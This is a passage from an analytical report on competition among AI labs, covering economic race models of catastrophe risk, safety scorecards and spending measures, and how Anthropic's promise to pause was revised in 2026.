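The monthly discount rate r is 0.25 percent, and there are N = 3 labs. The prize is half of what the labs stand to gain, so π = 0.5 (not the same quantity as Polborn's π). κ = 0.075 measures how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning. A racing lab's hurdle is 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Part of the gap exists because each lab counts only its own third of the danger, but most of it exists because a lab that speeds up reduces its rivals' chances of winning, which no lab can do when all must move together.

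In the model, racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the labs all follow the rule that maximises their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 5.8 percent, because they cut capability research almost to a halt, at 0.06 percent of computing power. If the rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most twelve months, the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

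Gan also lets one lab slow down on its own while the other two respond as they like.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab holds back | Chance of catastrophe if all labs do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In Gan's model, each lab's research adds to the total danger. A leader who gives up nearly all capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of the reduction if every lab faced the same limit. Most of the improvement comes from removing the restrained lab's own share of the danger, since the chance of catastrophe would be about 61 percent even if its rivals had carried on at full speed. In Polborn's model, the same restraint would not reduce the risk at all, because only the least cautious lab creates danger.

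How rivals respond to one lab's restraint depends on the ratio of the prize to what each lab keeps whether it wins or not. When all labs move at nearly the same speed, rivals slow down a little if that ratio is above N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is below. With three labs the threshold is three, which is the ratio Gan uses, so rivals barely react to a small act of restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda are more hopeful. They told the Harris School of Public Policy that competitors should slow down when a firm convincingly commits to moving cautiously and spending more on safety. Making such a commitment convincing is difficult for a lab whose leader could change his mind or lose his job.

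These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as judgments. He also assumed racing labs put half their computing power into capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

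Gan chose κ to make the labs in the model race as fast as he had assumed. The model can therefore be used to estimate how strong the contest for the prize would have to be to explain that speed, but not to show that competition drives real labs. If the prize did not depend on speed at all, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall to 12 percent, even without a common rule.

### Publishing research and auditing safety

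Gan finds one other arrangement that slows the labs as much as a common rule does, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead by speeding up. Each lab's research also moves all the labs forward together, so a lab can no longer ignore the danger that its work adds at the others. Labs that care only about their own payoffs therefore choose the coordinated pace.

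In practice, publication falls short of this ideal. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it does, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals can also read what domestic labs publish, a possibility Gan leaves out. He assumes the danger is AI that escapes its developers' control, so his result has little bearing on criminals who misuse a model that anyone can download. His argument also concerns research findings, and a company can release a finished model's weights without revealing how it made the model.

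Safety audits reduce the risk less in his model. He concludes from it that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits, would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Audits might still push labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe under racing would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Labs would offset some of the benefit by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of computing power, leaving less for customers. With a 25 percent safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

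For these results, Gan treats the accord as a fixed increase in effort and does not model how well the audits would work. A company might delay a model if an auditor found something alarming. Gan makes the narrower point that a lab with better safety controls still has just as much to gain by arriving first.

### Trusting a rival to stop

In Polborn's and Gan's models, every lab knows what its rivals want. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), prompted by remarks that Hassabis and Amodei made at Davos, models what happens when a leader doubts that his rival would ever stop. In the model, two firms each decide when to stop advancing their technology for good, and the danger depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Once the danger is high enough, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did too.

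If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither will race past the point where the percentage gain in profits from one more step is smaller than the added risk of losing them all. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will notice and have no reason to go on. If the rival notices only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while the rival keeps racing and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, one possible equilibrium is that both firms race until disaster.

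Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's rival may be either rational or a type that never stops. A firm's trust is the probability it gives to its rival being rational. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. When trust is medium, rational firms might stop at once or never. When trust is high, stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks quickly as trust grows. With the numbers used in one of their charts, trust is low below about 9 percent and high from about 17 percent. These thresholds are surprisingly low, but the example also assumes that the danger of continuing is twice as large as the gain.

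In this model, one leader's beliefs can affect another lab's conduct. A leader who seemed indifferent to human survival could cause a cautious rival to race, even if he would in fact have stopped. A cautious leader would have to persuade rivals that he is willing to stop and that he would quickly notice if they stopped. But better monitoring doesn't always help him. When firms can see a stop sooner, each loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped first, and at medium levels of trust this can undo an agreement to stop together.

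Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can adjust their speed at any time while safety research advances at its own steady rate. The main equilibria depend on how dangerous it is for capabilities to get ahead of safety. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. If it is intermediate, firms may either race or practise *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing capability growth without stopping it for good. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. Pacing is harder if firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds.

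The firms in that paper care only about profit, yet they can still choose restraint. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm a disaster would do to society, and that both firms would always race under a narrower range of conditions. Leaders' values could therefore move an industry from racing to pacing when the danger is near the level that separates the two. Far from that level, the danger and the profits would determine the outcome whatever leaders cared about.

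### When fear makes a lab go faster

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to a bleaker conclusion, that even a much larger catastrophe would not deter anyone from racing. The reason is that the catastrophe would hit every player equally. A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, C the harm it does, W the value of deploying the first powerful AI and L the value of coming second. A lab that compares going first with letting its rival go first gets:

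gain from going first = [(1 − p)W − pC] − [(1 − p)L − pC] = (1 − p)(W − L)

The harm from a catastrophe, C, cancels out, so a leader who thinks a catastrophe would be infinitely bad makes the same choice as one who thinks it would be a modest setback.

This depends on p being the same whichever lab goes first. Many people at a safety-minded lab presumably believe that their own system would be safer than a rival's. If p_own is the chance of catastrophe when their lab goes first and p_rival the chance when the rival does, the result becomes:

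gain from going first = (1 − p_own)W − (1 − p_rival)L + (p_rival − p_own)C

Now C matters, but it pushes the lab to go faster. If a leader puts the two chances at 10 and 12 percent and thinks a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as winning is good, then reducing the risk by going first is worth 20 times as much to him as winning itself. That is one possible reading of Coxon's remark that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but race anyway. It would also mean that leaders' beliefs about humanity's future do affect how labs behave, but by speeding them up.

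Two rival leaders can both reason this way, although at most one of them can be right about whose system is safer. Anyone who reasons this way also assumes that someone will go first soon. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a lab that stops can lead its rival to stop too, so a serious enough danger can deter firms. A leader who believes he is the safer builder therefore has a good reason to race only if he is also fairly sure that his own restraint would not lead rivals to hold back.

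### When customers pay for safety

Race models generally assume that safety makes a lab less competitive. Zuckerberg, in arguing against a coordinated slowdown, assumes that a lab that is careless about at least some risks loses customers. If he is right, then in Polborn's terms, giving an AI more freedom would at some point make it a weaker competitor. Labs would then stop loosening their limits even if their leaders didn't care about catastrophe.

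*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports part of this argument. It concludes that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. Customers notice when an agent deletes the wrong files, and preventing such mistakes is hard to distinguish from ordinary product improvement. But it also finds signs that companies neglect catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading firms rushing tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster that has never happened, particularly when most of its victims would be other people.

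Competition can also give firms a reason to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, and more so when rivals' technologies are similar. But firms may also delay so they can learn from a competitor's experiments without paying for their own. An outside observer could easily mistake this for caution, because a leader who holds back a model while a rival discovers what goes wrong may be acting on his values or saving money.

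### How well the assumptions fit

Most of these models assume that labs have equal abilities, but real labs differ. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that is ahead can pause until safety research or its rival catches up, while the firm behind keeps racing. A cautious leader might therefore have more room to act on his fears when his lab is ahead, and a lab could become less careful as its lead shrinks, even if its leader's beliefs stay the same.

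The assumption that all labs share the danger is reasonable for human extinction, which would not spare a careful company. It fits less well when a model helps someone commit fraud or break into a computer system. The company that built the model may then face lawsuits and lose customers to its competitors, so each lab has its own reason to take care. Race models of catastrophe may therefore be a poor guide to how labs handle everyday harms. Likewise, a lab's good conduct on everyday harms is weak evidence of how it would behave when a catastrophe was at stake.

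The race is also less intense when coming first isn't decisive. Gan finds that making the prize half as sensitive to a head start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, while making it twice as sensitive raises the chance to 81 percent. Nobody knows which setting is realistic. An early lead is less valuable if customers can easily switch to a better model, but a lab whose AI speeds up its own research might extend its lead until rivals could no longer catch up. A leader's expectations about how much an early lead matters may affect how hard he races as much as his feelings about humanity's future do.

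Finally, each model treats a lab as a single decision-maker with one set of values. Polborn's π is what the lab as a whole would give up to win, which may differ from what its chief executive would give up. If investors can replace a leader for being too cautious, π reflects what the investors would give up.

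## What can be measured: scorecards, safety budgets and confounds

Polborn's model depends on how much a lab's leaders would give up to win, which nobody outside the lab can see. Outsiders can see what a lab publishes, how its models behave in tests and, occasionally, what it spends on safety. Several organisations score labs on this evidence. Labs whose leaders fear AI mostly score higher, but most of them also have the strongest models and attract the most scrutiny, so it is hard to tell whether the leaders' beliefs, the strength of the models or the scrutiny explains the higher scores.

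### How the Safety Index works

The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, access for outside testers |
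| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the lab identifies, measures and treats risks, and who decides |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people, safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, public statements about risk, policy positions |

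The institute's staff gather evidence from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also send each company a survey, which had 35 questions in 2026. A panel of seven outside experts then grades the evidence from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), with each expert covering only the domains they know. The experts grade each company against fixed descriptions, not against the other companies. For example, a C for safety frameworks means that a lab outlines its risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance. Each expert decides how much each indicator counts. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain grades.

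The table compares the summer grades with those in the previous winter's edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and shows which companies answered the survey.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Only in 2026 |
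| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | Only in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | Neither time |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | Not in 2026 |

The changes in the top three companies' scores are too small to mean much. If a domain has three reviewers, the minimum in the winter edition, and one of them lowers a company's grade from B to C, the company's overall score falls by about 0.06. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores changed by less than that, and Google DeepMind's by barely more. OpenAI's letter grade still dropped from C+ to C on the summer scorecard, apparently because a C+ starts at 2.3. The larger drops among lower-ranked companies are difficult to interpret because the institute added indicators for incidents and military use between the editions, and the panel lost two members and gained one.

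Existential safety is the domain closest to what worried leaders say they fear. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in it, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three, which scored higher only because of their research and support for outside researchers. If their leaders' fears have influenced these labs, they have so far led to research papers more than to a safety strategy.

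A company's grade can also rise when it weakens a promise. Between the two editions, Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer said this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B−. A one-notch rise could be noise, but reviewers also praised the framework's detail, which may have outweighed the weaker promise.

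### What labs promise on paper

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked only at the frameworks themselves. Working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks, they assessed twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, giving a firm commitment ("we will") more than a vague one ("we may consider"). Two researchers split the first round of scoring by subject, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

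The criteria form four equally weighted groups, one of which is governance: who makes decisions about risk, and who checks them.

| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% |

The other three, Magic, Naver and Cohere, scored between 8 and 11 percent. G42's high rank deserves some suspicion because SaferAI helped write the Emirati company's framework. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so impossible standards can't fully explain the leaders' low scores.

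Anthropic leads only because of its governance scores. Without the governance criteria, OpenAI would average 33 percent and Anthropic 29. Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail an executive responsible for risk, and most of the others don't mention such a role. This fits the idea that founders have a lasting influence on a company through its formal structure, although a company can also create such a post to reassure outsiders.

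Elsewhere the scores don't closely follow leaders' fears. Google DeepMind, whose head signed the extinction statement, scored slightly below Meta, whose leaders did not sign it. DeepMind's governance score was about half that of Nvidia, whose chief executive dismisses the danger. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's score to its specific threat scenarios and its commitments to monitor released models, whereas DeepMind's framework relied more on discretionary wording.

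These scores measure promises. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. This is the simplest form of decoupling, and it can't lower a lab's score in a study that looks only at frameworks. The study also used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which still contained the stronger promise to pause.

Anthropic and OpenAI lead both this ranking and the Safety Index. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence in the index's safety frameworks domain.

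### Openness without fear

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, is narrower still. It measures how much companies disclose about their models and how they build them. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

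IBM isn't racing to build the most capable model and sells mainly to businesses, which have their own reasons to want documentation. Its score suggests that a company can be very open without a leader who fears extinction, and that openness is easier when a company has few technical secrets that rivals want. The leading labs have more to hide from one another, so a low transparency score could reflect competition as easily as carelessness.

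### Money, staff and computing power

Spending should be a better measure of a lab's priorities than documents. Gan assumes in a race model that each lab uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, but labs' own statements about their spending are hard to compare with that figure or with one another.

OpenAI made the most famous promise in July 2023, when it created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI smarter than people. It pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Altman had signed the extinction statement five weeks earlier. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Altman's fears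 may have inspired the pledge, but they apparently weren't enough to get the team the chips it requested.

In September 2026 the OpenAI executive Mark Chen gave a new figure of 5 to 10 percent of compute moved to safety. This may be more computing power than OpenAI originally pledged, because that pledge was 20 percent of what it owned or had contracted for in 2023. If a company's computing power grows tenfold, 20 percent of the old stock is 2 percent of the new one, so 5 percent of the new stock is more than twice the original pledge. The comparison also depends on whether the total includes the chips that serve customers, and on what counts as safety. Work that stops a model from insulting customers might qualify under one definition and not another.

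Staff transfers, such as Anthropic's in late 2026, raise the same difficulty, because they show a change but not how many people were doing the work before. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked in their safety research teams. Five companies returned the 2026 survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team working on immediate product safety. Z.ai had reported 20 to 30 in the winter survey, but that figure covered three teams, including one for post-training, the later stage of building a model, so the two figures can't be compared. OpenAI listed eight areas of safety work, and Anthropic and Meta named their teams, but none of the three gave staff numbers for them.

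Grants to outsiders are easier to see. OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a British government fund for independent research. A Google DeepMind fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion, but that covers curing diseases as well as "AI resilience", so it can't be treated as a safety budget. None of these figures includes what a lab spends on its own safety staff and experiments, which is probably the larger part of its safety spending.

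A stock market listing would help only a little, because American accounting rules require a listed company to report its total spending on research and development, but not how much of that went to safety research.

Counts of published papers at least apply the same definition to every lab. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman compiled a list of papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI, and the Future of Life Institute extended it to May 2026.

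| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The list has no papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. This is the clearest numerical gap between the top three labs and the rest, and it is hard to dismiss as a reviewer's opinion. But the table doesn't adjust for lab size, and it counts a short note the same as a year's work. Labs also publish safety research partly to recruit safety researchers. Anthropic's annual output nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025 while Google DeepMind's fell by a third, and neither lab changed its leader, so something else must explain those trends. Part of the explanation may be that the institute took over the counting in mid-2025.

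### Four worried leaders

When reviewers graded the nine labs in the Safety Index, four had a leader known for voicing fear about AI: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI. Their summer scores average 1.90, and the other five labs average 0.77. Of the 126 possible groups of four labs, only four, including this one, have an average at least that high. That is about 3%, which would count as statistically significant by the usual standards of social science.

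The result depends on how one classifies the leaders. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek put his name to a paper that calls AI agents untrustworthy. If he counts as worried, 13 of the 126 possible groups of five, or about one in ten, do at least as well as the worried group. A result that changes this much when one leader is reclassified can't support a firm conclusion. The nine labs also aren't independent, since they copy each other's practices and hire each other's staff.

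The labs' grades fit their capability better than their leaders' fear of AI. The three highest scorers have led the field in capability for most of the past few years, and there are good reasons to expect that to raise their scores whatever their leaders believed. Testers have more dangerous abilities to look for in a stronger model, and governments have more reason to pay attention to it. A lab with large revenues can afford staff to run the tests and write the reports. The law would also tend to raise these labs' scores. Stelling and colleagues note that California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

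Labs may also behave alike because their staff share professional standards (normative isomorphism). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supply mentors to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, while the Future of Life Institute found no formal mentoring scheme at any of the other six labs. But a leader who didn't care about safety might never have hired people with those standards.

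xAI is the most awkward case for anyone who thinks fear produces caution. Musk has warned about AI for years, yet his lab got an F, and reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. His case shows that voicing fear isn't enough, but not that fear has no effect. Musk may hold his fear less firmly than he states it, or he may think that a lab far behind its rivals must catch up before it can afford to be careful. In race models, a leader with that second belief would cut corners however frightened he was.

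Meta is a partial comparison in the other direction. Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown and has plenty of money, and Meta scores twice as high as xAI but half as high as Anthropic. The gap between Meta and Anthropic could be due to Zuckerberg's beliefs or to Meta's weaker models. The institute kept Meta in the winter edition even though it had no model at the highest level of capability. Separating the two explanations would require a rich frontier lab whose leader doubts the danger, and none of the nine labs is one.

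### When silence looks like carelessness

The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a lab that does little on safety from one that discloses little. It can't verify what companies tell it, and it doesn't assess some important precautions, such as spending to protect model weights from theft, because labs rarely publish anything about them.

The Chinese companies' grades show how much this could matter. In risk assessment, where reviewers depend on what a lab reports about its own testing, Z.ai and Alibaba got an F while Google DeepMind and OpenAI got a C+. In current harms, where reviewers can also use outsiders' tests of the models, the two Chinese companies got a C− and the other two got a C. Part of the overall gap may therefore reflect differences in disclosure rather than in testing. Disclosure is useful because it lets outsiders find mistakes, but a lab can test carefully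 without publishing the results, or publish a long report on careless tests.

The survey adds to the problem. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh when it stopped answering, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth when it started. Judging by the letter grades, most of xAI's fall came from governance and information sharing, which both depend heavily on what a company chooses to reveal. But DeepSeek, which had never answered the survey, fell slightly further than xAI. Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of the lower-ranked companies, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

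Answering the survey can also hurt a company. OpenAI said that outside testers finished their work only after many of its own staff had started using the model. Reviewers treated this as a weakness, but they would have found it harder to criticise a lab for this if it had said nothing about the timing.

The index can also give a lab credit for its leader's fears, which makes any link between fear and the score partly circular. Its indicators include whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, whether the company endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether the company answered the survey.

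All three indicators belong to the information sharing domain, so leaving out that domain removes them. Averaging the letter grades in the other five domains gives Anthropic about 2.4, OpenAI 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.8, Meta 1.0 and xAI 0.3. The only change in the order is that Alibaba overtakes Z.ai. So the top three labs' lead doesn't come from their leaders' talk, although talk may add a little to it.

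### The graders' own views

The institute isn't neutral. It organised the 2023 call for a six-month halt that Musk backed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, several panel members share the institute's worries about advanced AI. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 extinction statement.

This could bias the grades in two ways. Reviewers who expect catastrophe may mark every lab harshly, which would lower the grades without changing the ranking. They may also change the ranking by favouring labs that share their view of the danger. xAI got an F despite Musk's support for the institute's campaign, which is evidence against simple favouritism. But the choice of indicators could still favour labs that share the reviewers' view. A lab whose leader worries mainly about concentration of power, as Zuckerberg says he does, would earn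 few points for addressing it.

Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release open weights, because their customers decide how to adapt the models and can add their own safety controls. The objection has some merit for indicators such as protection against fine-tuning (further training, which can remove a model's safeguards), since a company can hardly protect weights that anyone can download. But the institute counts open weights as a form of access for outside researchers, and Z.ai and Alibaba, which also release them, both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

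### What a better comparison would need

A stronger study would measure belief and conduct separately. One group of researchers could classify what leaders said before they had a product to sell, without knowing how their labs scored. A second group could grade evidence about safety practices with the companies' names removed, although experts would recognise many labs from the details.

Measures of conduct should be hard for a lab to improve just by writing more. One is the share of research computing power that goes to safety, defined the same way for every lab and checked by an auditor. Another is how long outside testers have a model before its release. A third is whether a lab releases the same version it tested. The survey already covers this, and Google DeepMind answered that it had made minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and hadn't mentioned them in the summary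 it published with the model. Small admissions like this are easier to compare across labs than a reviewer's overall impression.

More companies would also help. With nine labs, a statistical model used to separate the effect of fear from those of wealth, capability and legal exposure would have almost as many unknowns as observations. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would add rich companies whose leaders hold a wider range of views, though these companies don't all compete at the frontier in the same way.

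Repeated measurements before and after a change of leader would be even more useful. Hassabis's departure as DeepMind's chief executive lets researchers compare the lab's safety spending, testing and release decisions under him and his successor. Data from OpenAI and Anthropic over the same months could help them account for market pressures that affected all three labs. Hassabis is staying on as chairman, so even a real difference between him and his successor might take years to appear.

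## Anthropic's promise to pause, and how rivals copied and loosened it

Amodei has run Anthropic since it began, so its history can show how growing competition affects a worried leader's promise. In September 2023 the company promised to stop building more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others adopted similar policies. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and three of its rivals had weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

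### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy less than four months after Amodei signed the extinction statement. It modelled the policy loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each *AI Safety Level* (ASL) is a set of precautions for models with particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic classed its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks do, or if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

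Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. Before releasing one, it had to have experts attack the model's safeguards and find no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build a stronger model but couldn't yet meet these standards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and stressed that it was acting unilaterally.

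Anthropic also wrote, in a footnote about measuring risk, that the danger of other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be dangerous. It allowed for an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

The promise did little to restrict Anthropic at first, because the company had no model that needed ASL-3. But Anthropic expected the ASL-3 rules to become "difficult, binding constraints", possibly within a year or two.

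### Smaller changes before 2026

In the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic kept its central promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but relaxed some of the rules around it. Early signs of self-replication now triggered only further testing, and the company could wait six months between tests instead of three.

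On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) discloses ways it fell short of the policy's first version. For example, its latest tests had finished three days late, and some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These lapses were minor, but Anthropic responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between tests.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people trying to make weapons were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the model than by stealing it. That may be right, but because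 the change came so soon before the release, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic was making a technical correction or lowering its standard.

The policy still affected what Anthropic did. To meet ASL-3, the company built *classifiers*, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content, especially help with chemical and biological weapons. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says that it applied these protections as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, and that their cost was reasonable.

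### What version 3.0 changed

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the company's own plans from the precautions Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide precautions, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required Anthropic to take whatever precautions would keep risk acceptable at each level of capability.

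Anthropic replaced the general promise to pause with three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. These commitments mostly concern *highly capable* models, meaning models that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
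| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments don't cover the situation that worries people most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic's firmest promise applies when it is well ahead and a pause would harm it least. A rival can also end that pause by catching up.

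A conditional promise could in theory do more good than an unconditional one. If rivals know that Anthropic will be careful when they are, they have another reason to be careful. But the second commitment requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. That slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic remained free to stop. It said so explicitly in April, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the three commitments don't cover. Neither addition requires it to stop.

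In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and its board must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks other companies already create. It must also publish a safety roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. In October it added a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

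### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic mainly argued that one careful company can't make AI safe. If it paused while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. In Polborn's race model, one lab's restraint achieves nothing. Anthropic goes further and claims that a pause by one lab could leave the world less safe. The company acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

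Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A slower laboratory trial also gave unclear results. The American government had shown little interest in safety rules. And one company alone might be unable to take some of the precautions that future models would need. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

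The ambiguity of tests doesn't explain why the promise should depend on competitors, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can treat it as dangerous, as Anthropic did in 2025. The impossible precautions are a better explanation. If Anthropic couldn't take them, keeping the old promise might have meant pausing indefinitely while rivals continued. Anthropic could have avoided this by setting easy standards for the higher safety levels, but it said that would undermine the policy's intent.

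Anthropic's models were also getting closer to the higher thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety argument, but not automatically a pause. Still, Anthropic withdrew its promise just as it was starting to look harder to keep.

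One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That remark and the timing both suggest that Anthropic weakened its promise because of competition. A drop in Amodei's fear of AI is an unlikely explanation, since he had written only a month earlier that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. His beliefs could still have played a part if he thought the world would be safer with Anthropic at the frontier than with only its rivals there.

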